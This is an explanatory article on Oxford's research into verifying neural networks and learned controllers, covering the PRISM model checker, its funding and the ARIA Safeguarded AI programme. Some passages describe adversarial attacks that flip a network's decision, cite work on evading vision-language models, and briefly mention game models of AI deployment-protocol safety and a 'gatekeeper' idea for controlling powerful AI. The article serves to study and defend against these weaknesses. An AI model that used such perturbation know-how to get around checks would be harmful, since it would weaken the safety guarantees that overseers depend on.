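# Probabilistic verification of neural networks and learning controllers at Oxford

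## What it means to verify a neural network or a learned controller

Formal verification means proving, by computation, that a mathematical model of a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have applied it to communication protocols, hardware and software for decades. Two groups in the Department of Computer Science at the University of Oxford are trying to extend it to systems containing neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data instead of having it programmed line by line. Marta Kwiatkowska's group, which developed the verification tool PRISM, works on the decisions of trained networks and on agents that act under uncertainty. Alessandro Abate's Oxford Control and Verification group (OXCAV) studies the control of dynamical systems through models "built from first principles or learnt from data".

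Both groups want a proof, whereas most of machine learning accepts a performance score. Kwiatkowska (2025) contrasted the need for provable guarantees in high-stakes uses with a research community that "focuses on performance" in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, a talk in Amsterdam.

### Why a good test score is not enough

Image classifiers are usually evaluated by their accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled images not used in training. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that this measure can miss serious failures. For every image they tried, an optimisation procedure found a barely visible change that made the network classify the image differently. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

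Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network for reading handwritten digits that got 1.64% of its test images wrong and none of its training images. Changes tailored to that network, with an average size of 0.058 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, made it wrong on every training image. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors. The bad inputs lie in what they called "pockets", which random sampling seldom hits. Testing ten thousand noisy copies of an image without finding an error therefore shows something about how the network handles typical noise, but very little about whether a bad input exists.

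Newer work suggests that adversarial examples are not limited to early networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that a convolutional network, a standard design for images, with random weights typically has an adversarial example at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d from an input x made of d numbers, which is essentially as near as one could be. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388. One step of gradient descent finds such an example with probability at least 0.95. The theorem covers untrained networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions, so it does not settle the matter for trained networks, but it suggests that a bad training run is an unlikely cause. Current models that combine images and text are also vulnerable, according to *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*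 (2026).

In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) reproduce a dashboard-camera image in which turning a single pixel green changes the network's answer from red light to green light. They concede that the example is arguably artificial, but a driver at that junction cares about that one decision, which an average over many images does not address. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) made this distinction at the start of the Oxford work, in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. They wanted to know whether an individual decision was safe, rather than the classifier's overall risk, which is the probability of an error weighted by how often each kind of image turns up.

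### The verification problem

For the purposes of proof, a neural network is a function f that turns a list of n numbers, such as pixel values or sensor readings, into a list of m numbers. These outputs might be scores for each possible decision, with the highest score determining the outcome. The network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, x), so positive numbers stay the same and negative ones become zero.

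Kwiatkowska and Zhang use an example small enough to check by hand, with two inputs, two hidden layers and two output scores:

- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

The input (1, 0.5) gives z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = 0.5, then z₃ = 3 and z₄ = 0, and finally the scores y₁ = 3 and y₂ = −6. This tests a single input, but a proof covers all of them. Because z₃ and z₄ are outputs of a ReLU, they are never negative, so y₁ is at least zero and y₂ is at most zero. The first score is therefore never below the second.

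In general, a verification problem is defined by a precondition on the inputs of a network or controller f and a postcondition on its outputs. The verifier must prove that f(x) meets the postcondition for every input x that meets the precondition. A single counterexample, an input that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition, disproves the claim.

The most studied case is local robustness, which concerns one input x and a perturbation set around it, usually all inputs within a distance ε. The precondition is that an input lies in this set, and the postcondition is that the network gives the same decision as at x. A proof of this for one input x is a robustness certificate, and the largest distance for which the property holds is the maximum safe radius at x. A network can be robust at x and still make the wrong decision there, so Kwiatkowska and Zhang tie their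 formal definition of robustness to the true label.

The choice of distance determines which changes a certificate covers. Under the ℓ∞ distance, which measures the largest change to any single number, a small ε allows a faint change to every pixel but not a large change to any one pixel. An ℓ∞ certificate with a small ε could therefore hold for the traffic-light image without covering the green-pixel change.

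The precondition also depends on a human judgement, because nobody has a formal specification of what a car looks like. Huang and colleagues have the user specify a region around the image and assume that a human would give every image in that region the same label. The proof starts from that assumption.

### Sound, complete and slow

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it can certify every true claim of the kind it handles, so that it never has to return "unknown". A certificate is useful only if the method is sound, but many practical tools give up completeness to gain speed.

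The small network above shows the drawback of this. Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the requirement is that y₁ never exceeds 6.5. The requirement holds, because the largest possible value of y₁ is 6, at the input (1, −1). A crude method that tracks only the range of each unit gives z₁ and z₂ an upper bound of 2 each, and so gives z₁ + 3z₂ an upper bound of 8, even though z₁ and z₂ cannot both be 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, so the method returns "unknown". Linear relaxation, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines, lowers the bound to 7, which is still above 6.5. Splitting the problem into cases would prove the requirement.

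Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input through) or inactive (it returns zero). Once every unit's state is fixed, the whole network is linear and standard methods decide the question quickly. Case splitting is difficult because n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks of 300 ReLUs, which have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations.

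A cleverer method probably can't avoid the explosion in general. Katz and colleagues argued that finding an input that meets given linear conditions on inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case. Their argument translates one such problem, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses of the form "a or b or c". If true is 1 and false is 0, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. "Not a" becomes 1 − a. The network adds up the outputs for all the clauses, and the sum can equal the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies them all, so a fast verifier for networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

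The original proof had gaps, including one in how it forced real-valued inputs to behave like 0 and 1. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired them, confirmed the result, and showed that the problem is already hard with one hidden layer and one output, so the hardness does not depend on depth. It also showed that the problem becomes tractable when the number of ReLUs is bounded, which indicates that the hardness comes from the case splits. Verification can be harder still for networks that run on real hardware with low-precision numbers. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) notes in its survey of earlier results that verifying such networks against bit-level requirements is PSPACE-hard, which is believed to be a higher level of difficulty.

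In practice, though, verification can take far fewer splits than the worst case. Katz and colleagues verified 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Their solver split only on the ReLUs it had to, and its splits were nested far fewer than 300 deep. At one test input, it found an adversarial example within a distance of 0.05 and proved that none exists within 0.025, so the maximum safe radius lies between the two. Solving time grew steeply with the size of the perturbation set. At another input, a proof for distance 0.01 took 6 seconds and a proof for distance 0.1 took about four hours.

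### When the network acts repeatedly

Unlike a classifier, which finishes once it gives an answer, a controller works in a loop. It reads the state of its surroundings, picks an action, the surroundings change, and it reads the new state. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes controllers of this kind as state-feedback functions, which map the current state to an action. Requirements for a controller concern the whole sequence of states, and a guarantee about each individual decision does not guarantee where the system will be after a thousand decisions.

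The simplest model of such a history is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another that depend only on the current state. In a Markov decision process, or MDP, an agent picks an action in each state, and the action determines these probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid of six cells. In one cell, the action "east" moves the robot east with probability 0.6 and leaves it where it is with probability 0.4. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and once it is fixed, chance alone determines how the robot moves. If the policy is to keep trying "east", the robot leaves that cell within three steps with probability 1 − 0.4³, or 0.936.

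Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements over time. Its main operators are F (eventually), G (always) and U (until), and P puts a probability on the whole. Three requirements for a robot of this sort might read:

- Whatever policy it follows, the robot reaches the goal within 10 steps with probability at least 0.8: `P≥0.8 [ F≤10 goal ]`.
- What is the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching the goal without first entering the hazard? `Pmax=? [ ¬hazard U goal ]`.
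- Whatever policy it follows, with probability at least 0.99 every low battery leads at some later point to a recharge: `P≥0.99 [ G (low → F charged) ]`.

The middle one is a reach-avoid requirement, written as a question, while the others are claims. Answering it produces a policy as well as a number, so the methods that check a controller can also construct one. Researchers call this synthesis.

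MDPs in this form have finitely many states, but a drone's position and speed vary continuously. Abate points out that most model-checking tools do not apply directly to such systems. One approach is to build an abstraction, which is a finite model with a proved relation to the original. Another is to find a proof certificate, which is a function over the states whose properties imply the requirement.

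### Four things called probability

The word "probability" turns up in nearly every guarantee from the two groups, and it does not always refer to the same thing.

- It can mean chance in the modelled environment, as with the robot whose move east succeeds with probability 0.6. The number is part of the model, and if the real floor is more slippery, the proof concerns some other robot.
- It can mean a share of inputs. For the small network above, Kwiatkowska and Zhang compute a region that provably yields y₁ ≥ y₂ and that fills 94.3% of the input square. The true share is 100%, as the hand proof shows, so 94.3% is a guaranteed minimum. It is a ratio of volumes, and it becomes the chance of a good outcome only if inputs arrive evenly spread over the square. An adversary would not oblige.
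- It can mean uncertainty about the weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights in place of fixed values, and a guarantee might state that, given the training data, there is at most a 5% probability that any change within the perturbation set alters the decision on a certain X-ray. Kwiatkowska and Zhang warn that standard ways of computing such distributions tend to understate the uncertainty.
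- It can mean confidence in a sampled estimate. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe statistical model checking, which simulates a system many times and attaches a statistical guarantee to the result. If 1,000 independent runs contain no crash, then with 95% confidence the probability of a crash in the simulator is below 0.3%.

A single result can combine several of these. In "With 99% confidence, the controller reaches its goal with probability at least 0.9", the 99% concerns the sampling and the 0.9 concerns the environment. Collecting more samples can raise the confidence, but it doesn't change how likely the controller is to reach its goal. Abate makes a related distinction for models of physical systems, between uncertainty that more data would reduce and disturbances that more data can't remove.

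Readers need to know which model a guarantee covers, which requirement it establishes, and which assumptions it depends on. For example, Katz and colleagues verified properties of the aircraft networks alone, leaving it to future work to verify that following the networks' advice prevents collisions. One requirement was that "clear of conflict" should never be the lowest-ranked advice when the other aircraft is far away. The solver found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers then judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong, apparently deliberate bias towards repeating their previous advice. The solver also used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, while its soundness proof assumes exact numbers. The researchers listed closing this gap as remaining work.

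## The people, funding and collaborations behind the work

Marta Kwiatkowska began in the theory of concurrent programs and Alessandro Abate in the control of physical systems, and both later took up neural networks. Public funders have paid for most of the work since.

### From concurrent programs to neural networks

Kwiatkowska studied and taught at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków and took her doctorate at the University of Leicester in 1989. Her thesis, *Fairness for non-interleaving concurrency*, is in concurrency theory, the mathematics of systems that run several processes at once. A fairness condition rules out histories in which some process is always ready to run but never does. Probability offers another way to handle this problem. If a scheduler gives each of five waiting processes a one-in-five chance of running at every step, the chance that a particular one is still waiting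 after 20 steps is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, and it approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

Kwiatkowska's students began research on probability at the University of Birmingham, where she worked from 1994 to 2007. The University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska* page lists Gethin Norman's thesis on the semantics of probabilistic processes (1994–97) and David Parker's on implementing model checking for probabilistic systems (1998–2002). Kwiatkowska has led the development of PRISM since 2001, and in 2024 she, Norman and Parker shared a Test-of-Time award for it from ETAPS, a group of European software conferences. By February 2026, PRISM had more than 100,000 downloads, and research teams outside the group had published over 700 papers that use it.

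She moved to Oxford in 2007 as the first female professor in its computer science department. In 2018 she became the first woman to win the Royal Society's Milner Award, and in 2019 she became a Fellow of the Society and received the British Computer Society's Lovelace Medal. The citations for the fellowship and the medal are about probabilistic and quantitative verification, so these honours recognise PRISM and the theory behind it more than the newer work on neural networks.

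Her students' thesis titles show roughly when the subject changed. Those who started between 2005 and 2011 wrote about topics including wireless networks, medical devices and DNA nanotechnology. Min Wu, who started in 2015, wrote about the robustness of deep neural networks. Xiaowei Huang joined as a research officer the same year and was first author of the 2016 paper on verifying image classifiers. Most later students worked on some form of machine learning.

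### From hybrid systems to learned controllers

Abate is Professor of Verification and Control, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate* page. His early work was on stochastic hybrid systems, which combine continuous quantities, discrete modes and chance. In a heated room, for example, the temperature varies continuously, the heater is either on or off, and the weather and open doors add random disturbances. A typical problem is to decide when to switch the heater on and off to maximise the probability that the temperature stays between 18 and 22 degrees all day.

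*Reachability Analysis of Controlled Discrete-Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, a 2006 paper that Abate co-wrote, deals with problems of this kind. OXCAV reports that the paper won a Test of Time award in 2024 from the conference where it first appeared. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers made Abate a Fellow for 2024 for work in the same field.

His group still studies such systems, but now the model, the controller or the proof certificate may be a neural network. Abate wrote *Fossil 2.0*, a tool that constructs proof certificates automatically, with Alec Edwards and Andrea Peruffo. It won a 2024 award for repeatability.

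A 2024 paper on reach-avoid requirements for Bayesian neural networks combines the two lines of research. Kwiatkowska and Abate wrote it with several of Kwiatkowska's former students. A Bayesian neural network learns from data how a system moves from one state to the next, and the method bounds the probability that a controller meets the requirement. The problem resembles that of the heated room, except that a network with uncertain weights replaces the physical equations. Kwiatkowska's group had experience proving properties of such networks, and Abate's group had experience reasoning about continuous systems over time.

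They had published together before. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists a 2021 paper on "rational verification" with both among its nine authors. Rational verification checks what a system of several agents will do if each agent pursues its own goals.

### Former members and partner groups

Parker has worked with Kwiatkowska for more than 25 years and has spent time at both universities. He was a research officer on one of her Oxford grants from 2010 to 2015 and an outside collaborator, based at Birmingham, on the next. By April 2025 he was a professor at Oxford. He and Nobuko Yoshida were then leading a project there that applies PRISM to AI systems for business processes, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Norman was also a research officer at Oxford, from 2007 to 2010.

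A robotics grant funded several of the people who worked on image classifiers. It paid for part of Huang's time at Oxford, from 2015 to 2017, and for Wenjie Ruan's, from 2017 to 2019. Min Wu finished her thesis in 2020 and worked until 2021 on a project backed by Innovate UK, a government agency that supports business innovation. Emanuele La Malfa (2019–23) extended the work on robustness from images to text.

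The specialists in uncertain weights started with more varied topics. Matthew Wicker's thesis (2018–22) was on Bayesian neural networks, Andrea Patane's (2017–21) was on Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and Luca Laurenti's (2014–18) was on random noise in molecular systems. All three then held research posts in Kwiatkowska's group and co-wrote the 2024 paper with Abate.

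With Abate, Hosein Hasanbeig worked on reinforcement learning from temporal logic, and Edwards worked on certificates. Mirco Giacobbe, now at the University of Birmingham, leads a project there on certificates for random systems, and Abate is on the team. Birmingham, which Kwiatkowska left nearly twenty years ago, therefore remains a partner. Radu Calinescu, a former research officer in her group, leads a related project at the University of York on building and verifying probabilistic models.

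### Who has paid for it

The table lists the main grants. The European Research Council (ERC) is the EU's funder of investigator-led research, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) is a British public funder.

| Grant | Dates | Funder and amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERIWARE | May 2010 to April 2016 | ERC, €2,060,360 | Verifying the software inside everyday devices |
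| Mobile Autonomy | 2015 to 2021 | EPSRC, £5 million for the whole programme | Making mobile robots safe and trustworthy |
| FUN2MODEL | October 2019 to September 2024 | ERC, €2,417,890 | Provable guarantees for machine learning and autonomous agents |
| FAIR | 2021 to 2026 | EPSRC | Responsible use of AI in financial services |
| ELSA | 2022 to 2026 | EU network, with a UK government guarantee for Oxford's part | Research on secure and safe AI |
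| "Erlangen" AI hub | 2024 to 2029 | EPSRC | Mathematical foundations of AI |
| SAINT | Active in 2026 | ARIA, within a £59 million programme | Certifying AI agents in uncertain surroundings |

Kwiatkowska led VERIWARE and later FUN2MODEL, and between the two projects machine learning went from a possible aid to verification to the thing being verified. CORDIS's *From Software Verification to Everyware Verification* describes VERIWARE's plan, which covered sensor-equipped devices that people rely on for services such as banking and healthcare. The plan mentions machine learning only as a technique that could help with verification while a system is running. The University of Oxford's *VERIWARE* page gives the same account.

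FUN2MODEL covered more than the robustness of neural networks. CORDIS's *From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning* sets out a plan to model agents that have beliefs, goals and preferences, including people who work with robots. The project's report to March 2024 describes results on robustness, Bayesian networks and games between several agents, as well as an experiment in which people played a trust game against a bot that used a model of human decision-making. The report still lists fuller integration of human cognition into the game models as future work, so the research on neural networks seems to have progressed faster than the research on modelling people.

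The amount for FUN2MODEL comes from Opendata, web and dolomites' *Project "FUN2MODEL" data sheet*. The University of Oxford's *Projects* page lists £2.4 million, which looks like the same figure with the wrong currency sign.

Paul Newman of Oxford's engineering department led Mobile Autonomy, a larger programme with Kwiatkowska as one of three co-investigators. According to the University of Oxford's *Mobile Autonomy Programme Grant* page, her theme was to guarantee that robots meet their design requirements and eventually to generate correct control software directly from those requirements. The Engineer's *UK research aims for pervasive mobile robotics* put the grant at £5 million and named BP, Nissan and Network Rail among the partners. Verification would have received only part of that money, since much of it would have gone to work on sensing and navigation.

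Kwiatkowska is also a co-investigator on FAIR and the Erlangen hub. The hub is named after Felix Klein's Erlangen programme of 1872, which classified geometries by their symmetries.

### How ARIA changed its plans

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body, funds Abate's SAINT project ("Safe AI ageNTs") through a programme that has changed direction since it began. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that SAINT aims to go beyond three restrictions of existing certificates, which give either a yes-or-no answer or a probability of some specific form, assume a single model of the agent or its surroundings, and cover one fixed requirement. Such a certificate could stop applying to a warehouse robot within a week if heavier loads change how the robot moves and the manager gives it a new task.

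SAINT also aims to connect proofs from SAT solvers, which determine whether a logical formula can be true, with the statistical guarantees that "probably approximately correct" (PAC) methods derive from samples. Giacobbe's project, in the same part of the programme, develops certificates based on supermartingales, quantities whose expected next value is never higher than their present value.

ARIA's original plan, from early 2024, went beyond building mathematical tools. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build support for the idea that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees. One part of the programme would develop the mathematics and software, another would spend £18 million on machine learning, and a third would test the results in areas such as energy networks and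 clinical trials.

In November 2025, shortly before applications for the main award closed, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme. David "davidad" Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and that he thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without a dedicated team. He had already concluded that the competition would probably end without a winner. The money involved was more than four times the combined value of Kwiatkowska's two ERC grants.

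ARIA then moved the applications part towards cybersecurity and dropped a planned second call for projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. Existing projects, presumably including Parker and Yoshida's work with PRISM, could run to their scheduled end. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann also gives a political reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Under the plan, the £18 million goes to the mathematical tools instead, and the programme ends in late 2027. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure.

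SAINT was largely unaffected by this. When Ammann took over, ARIA said that contracts, funding and objectives for the tooling teams would not change. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists SAINT and Giacobbe's project as active. It lists several others in the same group as closed, including one that Yoshida led at Oxford.

The programme has changed more than the project. Power grids and other physical systems were natural places to try certificates for controllers, but the programme is now concentrating on software security first. Ammann keeps physical systems as a later goal and calls neural certificates a promising approach for systems too complex for a conventional proof. The revised plan's reading list includes a 2021 paper by Abate, Giacobbe and two colleagues on training networks to serve as Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles down, much as falling energy shows that a pendulum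 will come to rest. There is still demand for this kind of work, but a large physical demonstration is less likely before the programme ends.

### Priorities, and the question of existential risk

Nearly all of this money is public, and none of the grants in the table comes from an AI company. The closest exception among Kwiatkowska's students is a Microsoft Research scholarship, which supported a thesis on DNA nanotechnology. The companies involved are mostly potential users of robots and controllers. They include Airbus and the partners in Mobile Autonomy. The University of Oxford's *EPSRC Impact Acceleration Account Projects 2022-27* (2025) lists a 2022 EPSRC-funded partnership between Abate, Airbus and the European Space Agency on AI for guidance, navigation and control.

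The funding fits the choice of problems. Engineers working on robots, aircraft and medical devices can write down what "safe" means, and regulators often ask for evidence of it. Public funding also makes it easier to publish the tools. The FUN2MODEL team promised open-source software, and ARIA expects its tooling projects to use open-source or permissive licences by default, so outsiders can check the programs as well as the theorems.

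Abate connects his work to existential risk only cautiously. In *Alessandro Abate*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, he starts with aeronautics, space and critical infrastructure, where engineers already have to assure safety. He expects this need to grow as AI systems interact with each other and with people. He writes that thinking about existential risks now is "perhaps draconian", but that engineers should be aware of how far AI might develop and spread. He cites research on safe reinforcement learning, with certificates for what an agent has learned, as relevant.

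Some of OXCAV's publications cover topics outside its profile. One 2024 workshop paper uses games to model safety evaluations of AI deployment protocols. Another paper, by Joar Skalse and Abate, studies what happens when a system infers someone's preferences from their behaviour using a wrong model of how the two are related. It won an Outstanding Paper Award at AAAI-23, a major AI conference that received 8,777 submissions that year. Both papers address problems that also concern researchers worried about highly capable AI, but neither depends on the belief that a catastrophe is likely.

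## How PRISM computes the probability that a system behaves correctly

PRISM takes a requirement in temporal logic and a text file that describes a system with random behaviour. It returns a true-or-false verdict, a probability or an expected cost. For a Markov decision process (MDP), it can also return the policy that achieves that probability or cost.

### From text to states

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal and can move fast or slowly. A fast move reaches the goal with probability 0.8, ends in a crash with probability 0.1, and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. For a slow move, the probabilities of goal, crash and staying put are 0.5, 0.02 and 0.48. In the PRISM language, the whole model is:

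```
mdp
module robot
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 = on the way, 1 = goal, 2 = crashed
  [fast] s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=0);
  [slow] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.02:(s'=2) + 0.48:(s'=0);
  [] s>0 -> true;
endmodule
label "goal" = s=1;
```

The PRISM manual calls each line that begins with square brackets a command. The brackets hold the name of an action. The guard follows the brackets and gives the condition for using the command. The possible outcomes and their probabilities follow the arrow, where `s'` means the new value of `s`. Two commands apply when `s` is 0, so the robot can choose between them. The last command keeps the robot in place once it has arrived or crashed.

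The property to check is `Pmax=? [ F "goal" ]`. It needs no separate condition for avoiding crashes, because a crashed robot never moves again and so cannot reach the goal.

PRISM first turns the text into a state space, which here has three states and eight transitions. A larger model has several modules, one for each component, and each state is a combination of values for all their variables. Commands with the same action name in different modules happen together. PRISM's explicit engine starts at the initial state and follows the commands until it finds no new states. The other engines begin with a matrix covering every possible combination of values and then work out which states the system can reach, according to *Explicit engine*, a thread in PRISM's user forum.

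### Storing billions of states

A table of transition probabilities between a million states would have a trillion entries, most of them zero. A sparse matrix stores only the nonzero entries, but it still grows with the number of transitions. PRISM can instead use a decision diagram, which uses repetition in the model to save space.

A binary decision diagram is a flowchart that reads a state one bit at a time and ends in yes or no. Where two parts of the chart would be identical, it keeps one copy. For example, 20 switches have about a million joint settings, and half of them have an even number of switches on. A diagram for that set needs only 39 decision points, because at each switch it only matters whether the count so far is even or odd. A multi-terminal binary decision diagram (MTBDD) ends in numbers instead. It can store the transition matrix by reading the bits of the current and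 next states and ending in the probability of moving from one to the other.

The saving depends heavily on the order of the bits. A diagram that tests whether two 20-bit numbers are equal needs 60 decision points if it alternates between the numbers, and more than three million if it reads all of one before the other. PRISM's documentation therefore recommends declaring related variables close together. According to PRISM's *Computation engines*, the fully symbolic engine, which uses diagrams for everything, often performs poorly when a model contains many different probabilities.

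The default "hybrid" engine stores the matrix as a diagram and the computed values in ordinary arrays. It can normally handle 10 million to 100 million states on a typical PC. The fully symbolic engine has handled 10 billion to 100 billion states in some case studies.

### Value iteration

Before doing any arithmetic, PRISM searches the graph of states for those where the answer is exactly 0 or 1. Here that settles the crashed state and the goal. The only unknown is x, the best probability of success for a robot still on its way. A fast move succeeds at once with probability 0.8 and returns the robot to the same position with probability 0.1, so it is worth 0.8 + 0.1x. A slow move is worth 0.5 + 0.48x, which gives the equation

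x = max(0.8 + 0.1x, 0.5 + 0.48x).

Value iteration solves this by starting from x = 0 and repeatedly putting the latest value into the right-hand side. The results are 0.8, 0.884, 0.924 and so on, approaching 0.5/0.52, or about 0.962. Always moving fast would give 0.8/0.9, or about 0.889. A slow move is less likely to arrive at once, but a robot that stays put can try again, and a slow move is 25 times as likely to arrive as to crash, compared with 8 times for a fast move.

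After k rounds, x is the highest probability of reaching the goal within k moves. The robot should go slowly unless it has only one move left, when going fast gives it a 0.8 chance of reaching the goal rather than 0.5. The best policy therefore depends on whether the requirement includes a deadline, which is easy to overlook when writing the requirement. Going slowly also takes more moves on average, 1.92 against 1.11, and PRISM can compute such expected totals if the user assigns a value to each move.

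PRISM obtains the policy by recording which action gives the maximum in each state. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2011) introduced this feature in *PRISM 4.0*, along with models with real-valued clocks.

### When to stop

Value iteration approaches the answer but generally doesn't reach it exactly, so the program needs a rule for stopping. By default, PRISM stops when no value changes by more than one part in a million between rounds, according to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*. For the robot, this happens after about 18 rounds, when the error is below one in a million.

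A small change does not always mean a small error, though. Imagine a robot stuck in mud, which on each attempt reaches the goal with probability 0.0000005, crashes with the same probability, and otherwise stays put. Its true chance of success is 0.5. The first round raises x from 0 to 0.0000005, so a program that stops at any absolute change below a millionth would stop there and return almost zero. PRISM's default test looks at the relative change and would do better, but it would still stop at about 0.25, after some 700,000 rounds. (PRISM's default limit of 10,000 rounds would produce an error message first.)

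Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* that this problem affects real tools. On a 41-state model built to expose it, PRISM returned 0.1943 when the correct answer was 0.5. On a model of an error handler that was not built for that purpose, PRISM returned 0.329 instead of 0.687. Errors on PRISM's standard benchmarks were much smaller. Of 294 combinations of model and property, 67 missed the intended precision of one in a million, but none was off by more than 0.01 when PRISM tested absolute changes. Users had mostly been getting good answers, but without a guarantee of their accuracy.

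Interval iteration, which Haddad and Monmege had proposed for probabilities, repairs this. It runs one calculation upwards from 0 and another downwards from 1. The true value always lies between them, so the program can stop when the gap is small enough. For the original robot:

| Round | From below | From above | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.980 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.884 | 0.970 | 0.086 |
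| 3 | 0.924 | 0.966 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.944 | 0.964 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.010 |

If the robot could also wait, staying put with probability 1, the downward calculation would never leave 1, because waiting is worth exactly x, whatever value x has. To remove such false solutions, the algorithm first merges groups of states in which a policy could stay forever. For expected costs, it must also find a starting upper bound, since a cost has no natural ceiling like 1. Baier and colleagues supplied ways to compute this bound and found that the extra running time was usually modest.

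*Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) reaches a sound answer differently. It runs the ordinary calculation, guesses an upper bound just above the result, and checks the guess. For the robot, one more round lowers a guess of 0.962 to 0.96176, so the guess must be a true upper bound. In difficult cases the method may need many guesses.

Interval iteration is still subject to rounding errors, as Baier and colleagues acknowledged. *Formally Verified Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration* (2025) proves one floating-point implementation correct, including its rounding, and adds it to mcsta, the model checker of another toolset called Modest. PRISM offers interval iteration as an option, but it still uses ordinary value iteration by default for MDPs. Anyone who quotes a PRISM result as a guarantee should therefore say which method produced it.

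### Several agents with their own aims

PRISM-games extends PRISM from MDPs, which have one decision-maker, to models with several. Its early versions supported turn-based games, in which each state belongs to one player. For these games, value iteration takes the maximum in states belonging to the player trying to reach the goal and the minimum in an opponent's states.

Turn-based models can give one side an unfair advantage. Suppose a robot picks one of two corridors and an opponent blocks one of them. If the opponent moves second, having seen the choice, the robot never gets through. If both choose at once, the robot can toss a coin and get through with probability 0.5. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020) added games with simultaneous choices, called concurrent games, in *PRISM-games 3.0*. At each state and in each round, the tool solves a small table of pay-offs by linear programming,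 and the resulting strategy may have to be random. In their example of two investors playing against a stock market, the turn-based version let the market react to the investors' choices and so understated the profit they could achieve.

The same release covers agents whose aims overlap only in part. Consider two users of a radio channel, each with enough energy for one transmission. A transmission succeeds with probability 0.9 if only one user sends and 0.3 if both do. Both do best by taking turns, so treating the other user as an enemy would be too pessimistic. Taking turns is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither user could gain by changing strategy alone. PRISM-games looks for the equilibrium with the highest sum of the users' success probabilities, here 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. Kwiatkowska and colleagues used the method to plan routes for two robots crossing a 10-by-10 grid in opposite directions,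 and the equilibrium gave a better average chance of success than a plan for one robot acting alone.

These guarantees are weaker in some ways than those for an MDP. An equilibrium gives an agent a strategy to use if the others also follow the equilibrium, but guarantees little if they don't. For requirements without a time limit, an exact equilibrium may not exist, so the tool computes an approximate one. For concurrent games, it also uses the ordinary stopping test for value iteration, which has the weakness described above.

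### Uncertain probabilities

The robot's crash probability of 0.02 is usually an estimate from an expert or a limited set of trials. An interval MDP replaces such numbers with ranges. Suppose a slow move reaches the goal with probability between 0.45 and 0.55 and crashes with probability between 0.01 and 0.08, while the figures for a fast move are exact. In the worst case, always moving slowly succeeds with probability 0.45/0.53, or about 0.849. Always moving fast still gives 0.889, so the cautious choice is now to go fast. These worst-case values are lower bounds on the chance of success for any probabilities within the ranges.

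Parker (2023) announced support for these models in *PRISM 4.8*. Interval MDPs also turn out to be useful as finite stand-ins for continuous systems.

### The current version and Storm

The latest version of PRISM, 4.11, came out on 9 October 2026. It extends support for costs and rewards, exchanges models with other programs faster, and lets the explicit engine solve MDPs by linear programming. PRISM is free and open source.

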